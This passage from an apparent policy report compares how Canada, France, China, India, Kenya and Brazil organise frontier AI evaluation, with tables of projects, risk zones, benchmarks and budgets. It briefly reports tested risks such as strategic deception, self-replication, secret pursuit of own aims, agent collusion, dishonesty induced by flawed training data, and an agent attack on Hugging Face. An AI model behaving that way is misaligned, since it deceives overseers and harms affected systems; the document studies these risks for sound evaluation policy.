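Canada's arrangement is close to a hub-and-spoke network, but the central office can direct only one of its partners, the National Research Council. CIFAR received C$27 million to run an independent programme, so the office cannot tell a CIFAR-funded professor to test a new model next week. It would have to ask the council or do the work itself.

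*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR spent C$2.4 million on 12 projects in 2025. Their subjects include disinformation, companion chatbots, fake evidence in court and language models' bias against certain dialects. One project comes closer to evaluating frontier models. The Vector Institute, a research centre in Toronto, tested 11 leading models for reliability and accuracy, but not for whether they could help someone cause serious harm.

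The National Research Council's side had 13 projects under way by late 2025, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing that helps the minister answer questions in parliament. The projects cover deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous agents, and new benchmarks. The briefing gives no results.

The same briefing mentions the institute's one known agreement with a developer, a memorandum of understanding with the Canadian company Cohere on safety research and testing. The briefing does not say whether Cohere will share unreleased models. Even if Cohere does, its models are less capable than the best from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the agreement would not give Canada access to the models that worry governments most.

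When Canada founded the institute, the government was still deciding which risks to test for and whether to seek access to models before release, a senior official told The Logic in November 2024. By July 2026, the department's page *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* listed joint testing with other countries but no results from the institute's own tests of frontier models. Canada may have results that it has shared only with ministers or allies.

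The table separates both countries' work by type.

| Country | Work | Who did it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Report on AI's hacking ability, December 2026 | ANSSI, Inria and PEReN | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
| France | PANAME, December 2026 | CNIL, Inria, ANSSI and PEReN | Privacy-testing tool |
| France | €13.5 million programme on AI evaluation | Inria | Research |
| Canada | Study of 11 leading models | Vector Institute, through CIFAR's programme | Evaluation of reliability and accuracy |
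| Canada | Advice on what evaluators should disclose, July 2026 | The institute | Guidance |
| Canada | Research agenda on AI-generated content, July 2025 | The institute, with Australia | Research planning |
| Canada | 13 projects chosen by the government | National Research Council and partners | Research, including new benchmarks |
| Both | Parts of the international joint tests | INESIA and the Canadian institute | Comparison of methods |

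Canada also funds alignment research through a partnership with Britain's AISI (Government of Canada, 2025). *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects have since joined AISI's Alignment Project and can each receive up to C$165,000 a year. None of this money is for testing dangerous capabilities.

### Are these networks cheap?

Canada's institute costs less than AISI, whose £66 million a year (about C$120 million) is more than twice the Canadian institute's budget for five years. After CIFAR's share, at most C$23 million remains for the Canadian office and the National Research Council, or less than C$5 million a year.

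France's costs are harder to judge. An ANSSI engineer who spends half the week on INESIA costs half a salary, even if the money never appears under INESIA's name. The network saves money if its members can reuse laboratories, software and experience, but not if it only shifts the expense to other budgets.

No public audit of either institute appears to exist. The closest is a French Court of Auditors report on the national AI strategy, available through the government information site Vie publique. The auditors found that the state had launched the strategy's 2023–2025 phase, in which it invested €1.1 billion, without first evaluating it. INESIA began in the last year of that phase, but the criticism concerns the whole strategy.

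Computing costs do not explain why Canada has published so little on dangerous capabilities. CIFAR's 12 projects received an average of C$200,000 each in 2025. Carnegie Mellon's ExploitBench runs used about US$108,000 of model time, or roughly C$150,000. An average CIFAR grant could have paid for that, but not for the researchers' salaries as well.

Laboratory trials in biology would be harder to fund. Active Site's trial cost about C$2.6 million, more than CIFAR's programme spent on all its projects in 2025.

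Canada's choice of other priorities better explains its record on cyber tests. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reports that the co-directors of CIFAR's programme planned to address known and emerging risks before longer-term threats to human survival. Cyberattacks belong in the first category, and Davidson lists preventing them among the programme's aims. But researchers choose which projects to propose, so a government that wants a particular test has to commission it. Canada's record is weak evidence that a network can't do such tests, because Canada set up its network mainly to fund research.

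### Quick to start, slower to publish

Both countries started some work quickly. France provided a private benchmark for a joint exercise published in February 2025, within weeks of INESIA's launch, so its institutions must have begun the work before INESIA formally existed. Canada announced its first ten research projects seven months after founding its institute, which is fast for academic grants.

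Larger plans took much longer. INESIA took 22 months to publish its cyber report. Inria's research programme has the same name as one that Inria and LNE agreed in May 2024 to set up. If it is the same programme, it took more than two years to begin.

It isn't clear that having several members caused these delays. Designing a new test takes time in any organisation, and even AISI, with far more money, needed five months to build its hardest cyber range. INESIA's members may also have finished parts of the work earlier and waited for the science day to release them. Still, the dates show that connecting existing institutions doesn't guarantee quick results.

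Neither country has publicly shown that it can test a frontier model in the few weeks that developers usually allow. Staff at the existing institutions have other duties, and ANSSI's experts may have to leave an evaluation to deal with a cyberattack. A network could avoid this by paying a few people at each member institution to work only on evaluations.

### Who signs the contract and who stops the test

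The division of work among separate organisations is a bigger obstacle than the lack of a separate legal body. AISI has no legal personality either, because it is part of a government department, but that department employs AISI's staff and can sign agreements for them, and AISI's managers can stop every test. Canada's office could also sign agreements through its own department.

INESIA's staff have four employers. If a developer shared an unprotected model with all four, the developer would need to know which one would be responsible for a leak and whether ANSSI could shut down a test at Inria. INESIA has not publicly answered either question. Neither INESIA nor Canada's institute has announced a common secure site.

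Both countries could solve much of this by giving one member the lead for each kind of test. In France, ANSSI could sign the agreements for cyber tests, keep the unprotected models on its own systems and invite researchers from Inria and PEReN to work there. Other members could still design tasks and check results elsewhere. In Canada, the National Research Council would be the natural choice, since it already takes on projects for the government. This would make the most sensitive part of each network more centralised but would not require a new institute or a large cluster.

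France has another possible route to closed models, because the European Commission can demand access and appoint independent experts. These could include researchers from INESIA's members. Canada has no equivalent and may depend more on its October 2026 agreement with Britain to explore coordinated evaluations. But Britain's AISI might not be free to share an unreleased model with Canadian testers, since its access depends on the developer's consent.

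A federation of universities would be harder to set up than either country's network. INESIA's members answer to the same state, which can choose a lead institution and accept legal responsibility if something goes wrong. Universities would have to agree on a lead institution, and that institution would have to accept liability for mistakes at universities it does not control.

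## China: dangerous-capability testing by state and university laboratories

China's laboratories mostly publish separately, unlike INESIA's members, and the association that links them does no testing of its own. Even so, Shanghai AI Laboratory had results on seven types of risk by July 2025, well over a year before INESIA's first report.

China's experience is only a loose guide for middle-income countries. In July 2025 the World Bank still classed China as upper-middle-income, slightly below the high-income threshold, and China may have crossed it since. Few other countries in that group have a state-backed laboratory that trains its own large models.

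### An association without a laboratory

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit in Paris. China was not part of the international network of safety institutes when that network formed, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents the association as a way for China to join international discussions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai that seemed to be competing to become the national institute. Forming a coalition meant the government did not have to choose between them.

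| Body | What it is | Role in testing |
|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Association based at Tsinghua University | Represents China abroad and advises the government; runs no tests |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research laboratory | Publishes the most detailed risk analyses |
| Beijing-AISI | Safety institute for the city of Beijing | Has built its own benchmark for frontier risks |
| CAICT | Research academy under the industry ministry | Tests and certifies models that companies enter |
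| Tsinghua University | Leading science and engineering university | Supplies many of CnAISDA's experts |
| Concordia AI | Social enterprise in Beijing | Monitors the risks of models from 15 developers |

CnAISDA has little formal structure and relies on shared personnel and government support. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later article by the same three researchers, reports that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own. An official from the national economic planning agency has confirmed that the government backs it, but its exact status is unclear. The state funds the members separately, through ministries, universities and laboratories. CnAISDA therefore lacks both the coordinating office of a hub-and-spoke network and the common testing rules of a federated consortium.

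Beijing-AISI draws staff from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where its director, Zeng Yi, is a professor. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Beijing-AISI's evaluation of frontier risks, and 17 of its 21 authors list both Beijing-AISI and a laboratory at the Institute of Automation. Beijing-AISI also co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which compares 24 countries' readiness to govern frontier AI.

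CAICT works more like a certification body. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, companies register their models, CAICT tests them in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publishes the results. A company that expects a bad result can presumably choose not to register.

China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding an article on AI in which the state promises more risk monitoring and evaluation. As Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China points out, the article is in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, which describes in general terms what the state will do. This general commitment is much weaker than the European Commission's power to demand access to a model.

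### How Shanghai AI Laboratory sets risk levels

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) then applied it to 18 models. The models included DeepSeek-R1, several versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and five closed American models, among them Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini.

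For each risk, the framework considers where someone would use the model, who or what would cause the harm, and which capabilities would be needed to cause it. It then sets two thresholds, a red line for an unacceptable outcome and a yellow line for a realistic scenario that could lead to it. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and suitable for routine use with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one in the red zone should not be developed or deployed further until its developer has reduced the risk.

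| Risk | Result for the 18 models |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All below the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research (a model secretly pursuing its own aims during development) | All below the yellow line |
| Self-replication (a model copying itself to other machines) | Most green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception | Most green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
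| Biological and chemical weapons | The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone given |

The biological and chemical result is the least conclusive. The tests measured hazardous knowledge, the ability to find mistakes in laboratory instructions, and how often the models refused dangerous questions. The laboratory acknowledged that it would need detailed threat modelling and deeper tests to say more. It assigned no risk zone to collusion because that risk also depends on the social system in which the agents operate.

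No model reached a red line, so nobody has yet had to respond to a breach. If one had, the laboratory could not have forced the developer to stop.

### Eight GPUs and some API accounts

The laboratory accessed all the closed models through their developers' APIs and ran most of the open-weight models itself on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. Eight A100s have at most 640 gigabytes of memory in total, while DeepSeek's models take up 685 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. The laboratory used outside APIs for DeepSeek and the largest Llama model, so the biggest model it hosted had only 72 billion parameters.

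At the rental prices used earlier for Kimi K3, eight GPUs would cost about $1,500 to $4,000 a week. The laboratory reports using eight GPUs for its general capability tests and may have used more machines for some of the risk experiments. Even so, many universities could afford to run a large part of the study.

The laboratory also develops its own language models, the Intern series, so it has much more computing power than these tests required and employs engineers who run large models every day. A university that rented the same eight GPUs would still have to find people with that experience.

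Access to American models is also uncertain. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic officially offers its API in mainland China. In March 2025 the US government put another CnAISDA member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its Entity List, which bars organisations under US jurisdiction from trading with the academy or transferring technology to it. One member of a network can therefore lose access to a model that the others can still test.

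A standard API account also comes with the developer's safeguards, so the results for closed models may understate what they could do.

The laboratory also made only a modest effort to elicit the models' capabilities, at least on the general agent tests. It limited each attempt to 75 messages and, on one of the two benchmarks, counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. This was a reasonable way to compare 18 models in 2025, but it could not establish the most a model could do in a long run.

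The cyber tests gave agents unrestricted internet access and let them install any software. After AISI's July 2026 incident, a laboratory that reuses this set-up with current models would need to change it first.

### The February 2026 update

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* by testing 13 newer models, eight Chinese and five American, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. The update covered five of the original seven risks but left out collusion and biological and chemical weapons, so it did not resolve the first report's greatest uncertainty.

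The laboratory made its cyber tests harder, expanding its own benchmark, PACEbench, to 32 simulated environments, 17 of them new. On Cybench, which was also part of the international joint tests, models quickly solved easy and medium tasks but failed those that needed long planning or complicated analysis of unfamiliar software. The models often succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they rarely recovered from mistakes.

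That finding was out of date within two months, when AISI published its results for Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model that could complete a long attack on its own. The two results don't conflict, but a government that relied on the February report in April would have underestimated the best models.

Liu and colleagues found that a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1–5% of its training examples were flawed. They also developed a training method that reduced the shift in models' opinions under manipulation by up to 62%.

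### Comparing results over time

Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 report also ranks models by a composite capability score, which is unsuitable for tracking a risk from year to year because the laboratory rescales each benchmark's results so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. It then averages the general benchmarks and the benchmarks for a particular risk separately, and weights the two averages equally.

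A model's score therefore depends on which other models are in the comparison. DeepSeek-R1 scored 47.9 on one set of programming problems, where results ranged from 3.3 to 62.9. Its rescaled score is (47.9 − 3.3) / (62.9 − 3.3), or about 0.75. If the laboratory added a model that scored 90, DeepSeek-R1's rescaled score would fall to about 0.51.

Concordia AI tries to track risk trends with a monitoring platform that covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The platform's first report was for the third quarter of 2025. Concordia's summary, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, reports that the highest risk index rose over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control.

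The scores on individual benchmarks are easier to interpret.

| Test | Best score a year earlier | Best score in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge useful for cyberattacks (WMDP-Cyber) | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| Exploiting software vulnerabilities (CyberSecEval 2) | 55.4 | 91.7 |
| Capture-the-flag challenges (Cybench) | 25.0 | 40.0 |

In biology, four models did better than human experts at correcting laboratory instructions. Safeguards were inconsistent. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20%.

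Concordia's risk index reflects a model's safeguards as well as its capabilities. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had consistently low indices even though they were among the most capable. The index is useful for judging how risky a model is in ordinary use, but capability scores matter more for open-weight models because users can try to remove their safeguards.

Concordia AI has kept the monitor running. In May 2026, its *AI Safety in China* announced a report which found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July and reported in August that the risk indices had risen "severalfold", though part of that rise could come from changes to the platform.

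### How good and how independent the work is

Outside opinion improved after the first Shanghai report. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues wrote that the quality and nature of evaluations by CnAISDA's members were sometimes unclear. In a later article for AI Frontiers, they called the Shanghai analysis a significant step forward but considered Chinese work on evaluation and safeguards far less developed than American and British work. They also cited Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had noted that the laboratory chose risks and methods close to those used in the United States and Britain. The laboratory had used AISI's Inspect software for some of its tests.

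The February update answered some of the doubts about quality by adding harder cyber tests. It still describes itself as "comprehensive" and "industry-leading", though it doesn't cover biology. A Tsinghua web page lists the 2025 report under Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) and describes it as adopted by international AI safety institutions, but doesn't name any.

Independence is a harder problem because the evaluators and developers are closely connected. Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models that compete with its own. Neither report includes its Intern models, which avoids self-evaluation but leaves readers unable to compare them with the others. Tsinghua hosts CnAISDA, and Tsinghua research also led to Z.ai, which develops the GLM models.

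The Chinese state also has influence over most of the evaluators. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents are generally Communist Party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national objectives. An evaluator in that position might hesitate to publish a result that embarrassed a leading Chinese company.

Concordia's first report is some evidence against that worry. It rated the American GPT and Claude families as consistently low-risk, but reported early spikes in risk for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax and a steep rise in biological risk for Tencent's Hunyuan. Concordia calls itself an independent social enterprise, so its willingness to publish these results is weaker evidence of what a state laboratory would do.

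Several Chinese laboratories have published broad risk assessments without a body like AISI, but they have not shown that a network can produce an agreed result. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Beijing-AISI published separate evaluations of frontier risks in the same month, and they do not appear to have repeated each other's tests. The Shanghai analyses also covered models that were already available, so they provide little evidence that a network could handle an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

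### Effects on releases

Two Chinese developers changed their plans in 2026 because of hacking risks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights over cybersecurity risks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). In October, Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights.

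Neither company is known to have acted because of results from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing-AISI, CAICT or Concordia. They could have based the decision on their own tests or on the joint assessment of Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI in July. A Chinese evaluator could also have advised them privately, but there is no public record of it.

Concordia has since found a more direct way to influence releases, by working with a developer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has five contributors from Concordia and three from Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. The collaboration gives Concordia a chance to shape the rules before the next model is ready. It also gives outsiders more reason to ask for a second opinion if Concordia later judges a GLM model safe to release.

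## India, Kenya and Brazil: evaluation capacity in middle-income countries

India, Kenya and Brazil are more typical of middle-income countries than China is. They have capable universities and some computing power, but their governments and companies mostly use models built elsewhere. India has planned a national network to test AI systems, though by October 2026 the government had not formally set up the institute meant to run it.

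### India's hub and its cells

The Indian government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025, together with a national pool of more than 18,000 GPUs. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke network. IndiaAI, the part of the IT ministry that runs the national AI programme, would set up the hub, and universities, research institutions and companies would join it to carry out projects.

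In May 2025 IndiaAI invited organisations to apply as partners. Each partner must create a "cell" that works as part of the institute, and the hub assigns work to the cells according to their expertise. On paper, this gives India's hub more control than Canada's office, which cannot direct the researchers that CIFAR funds. If a new model worried the Indian government, the hub could ask a cell to test it.

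Universities, companies and start-ups could all apply. A partner might therefore test a competitor's model, so the hub would need rules on conflicts of interest. Applications closed in July 2025, and IndiaAI does not appear to have published a list of the partners it chose.

Official statements about the institute's status conflict. IndiaAI's 2025 call for partners described it as already established. In July 2026 a minister told parliament that it "is being established", according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports that in October Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, was still waiting for its "formal constitution". The institute probably exists as a programme inside the ministry, without a settled structure of its own.

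### Little money for safety, plenty of GPUs

The IndiaAI Mission has a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.15 billion at an assumed ₹90 to the dollar (a crore is ten million). *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025), the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's answer to a question in parliament, gives the original breakdown. "Safe & Trusted AI", which covers the institute and all the safety projects, receives ₹20.46 crore, or about $2.3 million. That is 0.2% of the total and less than $500,000 a year, while computing receives 223 times as much.

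The mission has also spent more slowly than planned. *India AI Mission* (2026), from the Indian policy institute Takshashila, reports that the government cut the 2025–26 budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore and set aside ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. With the ₹19 crore spent in 2024–25, the ₹800 crore and ₹1,000 crore budgets bring the three-year total to less than a fifth of the five-year total.

GPUs are much easier to find. India's national pool has grown to more than 38,000, with another 20,000 planned, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours of subsidised computing for 237 projects. That is an average of about 39,000 GPU-hours each. Running Kimi K3 on 24 GPUs takes about 4,000 GPU-hours a week, so an average grant would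 cover nearly ten weeks.

Takshashila found that over 85% of the computing subsidy had gone to Indian developers of generative AI, so an evaluator might not get an average grant. The safety institute does not appear to have a reserved share. India's researchers also have two older public systems with a total of 656 Nvidia A100 GPUs, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. For comparison, Shanghai AI Laboratory used eight A100s to run most of the open-weight models in its 2025 risk assessment.

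Researchers at six Indian institutions, led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, are already building a multilingual model together, called BharatGen. The project has ₹235 crore, more than 11 times the entire original budget of Safe & Trusted AI, and is installing hardware at the participating IITs. An evaluation network could divide money and hardware the same way, but it would need much stricter security.

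### What the safety projects test

The ministry had chosen eight safety projects by February 2025. They cover bias in healthcare systems, synthetic data, privacy, fairness, explaining AI decisions, auditing algorithms, testing how organisations govern AI, and "machine unlearning", which removes particular knowledge from a trained model. The institutions involved include several IITs and a defence institute in Pune.

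Drishti IAS's *Safe and Trusted AI Ecosystem in India* (2025) reports that five more projects, on deepfake detection, bias and security evaluation, followed in October 2025. A year later, Shrivastava also gave the total as 13, so the programme seems to have added no projects in between.

None of the published descriptions mentions testing whether a frontier model could carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a weapon. The closest work is on security evaluation and unlearning. Security evaluation usually tests whether an attacker can manipulate a model, whereas dangerous-capability evaluation tests what harm the model could do to others. Unlearning could remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but evaluators would then have to check that the knowledge was gone.

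Good results on a bias test are weak evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, and vice versa. For example, a model could treat every caste fairly when assessing loans and still be very good at hacking into a bank's computer systems.

In August 2026, a group at IIT Madras and the company Josh Talks AI launched Voice of India, a platform that tests AI systems on Indian languages, accents, culture, law and safety, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026). In October, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". His complaint is too sweeping if safety includes everyday harms, but it is more convincing for dangerous capabilities, because the IndiaAI Safety Institute does not appear to have published an evaluation of any frontier model.

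India has people who could build such tests. A cybersecurity centre at IIT Kanpur specialises in protecting physical infrastructure. It has developed software for analysing malware and running honeypots, which are decoy systems used to attract and study attackers. Building a convincing decoy requires many of the same skills as building a cyber range.

### India's reasons

India's priorities are partly deliberate. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary by the government's press office, puts innovation ahead of restraint. According to Takshashila, the government spends on AI mainly to improve healthcare, farming and education. Most of the models in use come from abroad, and Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) quotes Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, as calling India "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models". He wants binding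 rules for uses such as hiring and credit, but only voluntary rules for the models themselves until an Indian laboratory trains a frontier-scale model.

This division of labour is sensible up to a point. A model's ability to hack a given system is much the same wherever someone tests it, so India can use a good British result. But British evaluators are much less likely to test whether a recruitment system discriminates by caste.

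Others in India want more oversight. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, argues for a regulator that could demand tests, investigate incidents and delay a release. He specialises in AI testing, so stronger rules might bring his company business. Before the government announced a national institute, Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued for one on commercial grounds, saying that Indian testing expertise could counteract burdensome regulation and make cross-border sales easier.

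India's current work and dangerous-capability testing overlap on language. The international joint tests found that safeguards were slightly weaker in languages other than English. An Indian university could check whether a model that refuses a question about a dangerous pathogen in English answers it in Telugu. This would test the model's safeguards rather than its underlying capability, but it needs only ordinary API access, a biologist and Telugu speakers, and few foreign institutes have all three.

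The government's priorities may also be changing. In October 2026, Shrivastava cited Anthropic's Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as reasons for proper regulation, and said India should help write the rules.

### Kenya and Brazil

Kenya belongs to the International Network, while India and Brazil do not. Kenya wrote fraud tasks for the third joint exercise and graded the answers, but there is no record of it running any of the tests itself.

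The obstacle was more likely a shortage of engineers with time to set up the tests and find the faults than the price of tokens. The exercise's cyber tests allowed each agent just under 3 billion tokens in all. At the prices AISI paid on "The Last Ones", that would cost about $35 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,400 with GLM-5.2.

Kenya's national AI strategy, published in March 2025, focuses on infrastructure, data and research. As a member of the Network, Kenya has a say in common guidance and can learn from institutes with far more staff. A useful next step would be for a Kenyan university to rerun part of a joint exercise on its own systems, so that Kenya could check how a test is set up as well as how it is graded.

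Brazil's main plan is also about building AI. In July 2024 the government announced R$23 billion of investment over four years, including a supercomputer intended to be among the five most powerful in the world. The plan allocated about R$103 million to regulation and governance, less than 0.5% of the total. India's split between building AI and making it safe is similar.

Brazil has university groups to build on, such as the University of São Paulo's Center for Artificial Intelligence, which was founded with IBM and the state research funder FAPESP and has worked on processing Portuguese. Brazil does not appear to have a national institute for testing frontier models. A modest start would be to write tests based on Brazilian systems, such as tests involving fraud through the instant payment service Pix, much as Kenya did with M-Pesa.

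### Comparing 24 countries by income

The World Internet Conference published a wider comparison in November 2026. It covers 13 high-income countries and eight upper-middle-income ones, including Brazil and China, which the World Bank still classed as upper-middle-income in July 2026. A third group, which combines lower-middle-income and low-income countries, contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India. Kenya is not in the sample.

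The researchers looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country funds AI safety research. They used the answers to grade each country on 22 indicators, from S (the best) through A, B and C to D. A grade of S or A means that a country has "relatively stable arrangements". Four of the indicators concern technical safety and evaluation, and the conference gives overall results for three of them:

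| Indicator | Share of the 24 countries graded S or A |
|---|---|
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Adversarial testing and evaluation of whole systems | Fewer than 40% |
| Controls on deployment | About one-fifth |

High-income countries did best overall. The other two groups were about equal, but the poorest group was particularly weak on technical safety and evaluation. That finding depends on only 12 grades (three countries on four indicators), so changing one grade would move the group's result by about 8 percentage points.

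The grades also measure published activity more than skill. For adversarial testing, a country can get an A if its institutions have published such tests of specific models and an evaluation of a complete system or agent. One active university group might be enough. An A is therefore no evidence that the country could safely test an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

Missing evidence counts as a "no", which penalises countries that publish little or have poor official websites. The writing group was Chinese, and China's grades are part of the upper-middle-income result. The conference gives no overall scores or rankings and does not apply its findings to countries outside the sample.

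### What five universities could do with $3 million, $10 million or $30 million

The budget below estimates what a middle-income country would have to spend for five universities over one year. The prices of tokens, GPUs and laboratory trials come from the cases described earlier, while the costs of staff, the secure site and new tests are assumptions.

- **Staff.** Each person costs $60,000 a year, including overheads. At the highest level this rises to $120,000, because there may not be enough specialists at the lower rate.
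- **Tokens.** Each model gets 60 attempts per cyber range, at $425 each. That is the price implied for Claude Mythos Preview with 100 million tokens. Running ExploitBench adds $12,000 per model, the average in Carnegie Mellon's runs.
- **GPUs.** Renting one costs $3 an hour.
- **Secure site.** Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes five employees and costs $300,000. Anything left pays for rooms, machines and outside security checks.
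- **New tests.** A cyber range costs $250,000. Half pays five people for five months, the time AISI needed for its hardest range, and the rest pays for servers and outside reviewers.
- **Laboratory trials.** Each participant costs $12,400, as in Active Site's American trial. A trial in India or Kenya would probably be cheaper.

| Item | $3 million | $10 million | $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $1.8m: 30 people | $4.2m: 70 people | $11.4m: 95 people at higher pay |
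| Tokens | $0.3m: 8 models on one range | $1.1m: 12 models on three ranges | $3.9m: 22 models on three ranges, with every run repeated at a second university |
| Rented GPUs | $0.1m: 24 for eight weeks | $0.8m: 64 for half a year | $2.9m: 64 all year, plus 560 for 30 days |
| Secure site | $0.3m | $1.0m | $3.1m |
| New tests | $0.5m: two ranges | $1.0m: four ranges | $2.5m: ten ranges |
| Laboratory trial | None | $1.9m: 153 people | $6.2m: 500 people |

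With $3 million, the universities could test open-weight models and the public versions of closed ones, repeat published tests and check safeguards in local languages. They could host a model as large as Kimi K3 for eight weeks, or spend the same money on 64 GPUs for three weeks and try light retraining. The secure-site budget covers only the staff on duty, so the universities would have to borrow a protected building, perhaps from a defence institute or a national computing centre.

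At **$10 million**, roughly what CAISI was due to receive in 2026, they could compare a dozen models on several ranges and spend months studying the internals of open ones. A developer would also have more reason to trust the secure site with an unprotected model. The laboratory trial is the weakest part of this budget because Active Site's trial, which was the same size, was too small to give a clear answer. The money might be better spent on computer-based biology studies or saved for a larger trial.

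The $30 million budget pays for that larger trial and for a month of full retraining on a model the size of Kimi K3. Even this network could not make a developer share an unreleased model, and the US government could still stop the network from using one.

Salaries matter most at the lowest level. If each person there also cost $120,000, the same money would pay for 15 people, or three per university, which is hardly enough to keep the tests working. If token prices doubled, the network would need another $300,000 or have to test half as many models.

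For India, $3 million a year would be more than six times the original average annual budget for Safe & Trusted AI, but less than 3% of the whole mission's budget for 2026–27. India could afford the smallest version by moving a little money from computing, while the largest would take more than a quarter of the mission's budget for that year.

### Pooling, secondment and local checks

Kenya might find even $3 million hard to justify, and there are cheaper options. The costs below use the same assumptions.

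| Option | Rough annual cost to one country | What it gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional pool | $300,000, if ten countries share the $3 million network | A share in one team and one secure site | Members have to agree on a host, and one refusal of access affects them all |
| Secondment | $600,000 for five people at $120,000 each | Staff who have worked at a larger institute | They may be unable to share what they learn, or may not return |
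| Others' results with local checks | $300,000 for four staff, plus ExploitBench runs on five models | A way to spot some weak or irrelevant results | Little protection when the original test is secret |

Woodward and Rogoyski propose a regional pool, among other remedies, for countries that depend on foreign AI. It would help most with costs that do not grow with the number of members, such as round-the-clock cover at a secure site. Neighbouring countries may also share languages, payment systems and types of infrastructure, so one test could serve several of them.

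The host country would see the pool's findings first and have the most control over them. Members might reasonably worry about this if a test used a realistic copy of their power grid. They could run such tests in their own countries and share only the software, the secure site and the negotiations with developers.

Secondment might be the quickest way to learn how to evaluate unreleased models. A researcher who spent a year at AISI could see how an experienced team elicits a model's capabilities, notices cheating and handles an incident. But developers' contracts or security rules might keep foreign visitors away from the most sensitive work, and those who did see it might be unable to brief their own governments. Some would also take better-paid jobs abroad. The home country could offer researchers a permanent post on their return and agree beforehand which methods they could bring back.

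Relying on others' results is the cheapest option, provided that local staff can do more than read the summary. They could rescore some of the original transcripts with their own code to catch errors like Singapore's in the 2024 pilot. They could also repeat a public test and add questions about local languages and systems. The World Internet Conference recommends starting with shared methods and joint evaluations before countries move towards accepting each other's results.

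Secondment and local checks work well together because someone who has run these tests abroad will know what questions to ask about later results. A small country could start with both and join a pool later.

### Whether to rely on foreign verdicts

Woodward and Rogoyski call dependence on foreign-controlled models a serious national security exposure. Dependence on foreign evaluations carries a similar risk. The institute that runs a test chooses which risks to measure and how much to publish, and its government may have an interest in the result. CAISI's role, for example, includes advocating for American interests. A government without its own evaluators cannot easily judge how strong the evidence behind a reassuring result is.

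Foreign tests may also miss local risks. AISI's main range imitates a small company network, which is a poor guide to the risk for an Indian electricity company with old equipment. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warns that if India waits, others will define what AI safety means for the developing world.

The best reply is that countries with few security specialists need them elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as default passwords and missing security updates. An engineer who spends a year measuring how well a model can hack is not fixing those problems in hospitals and banks. The country may also be able to do little with the result, since neither India nor Kenya can delay an American release.

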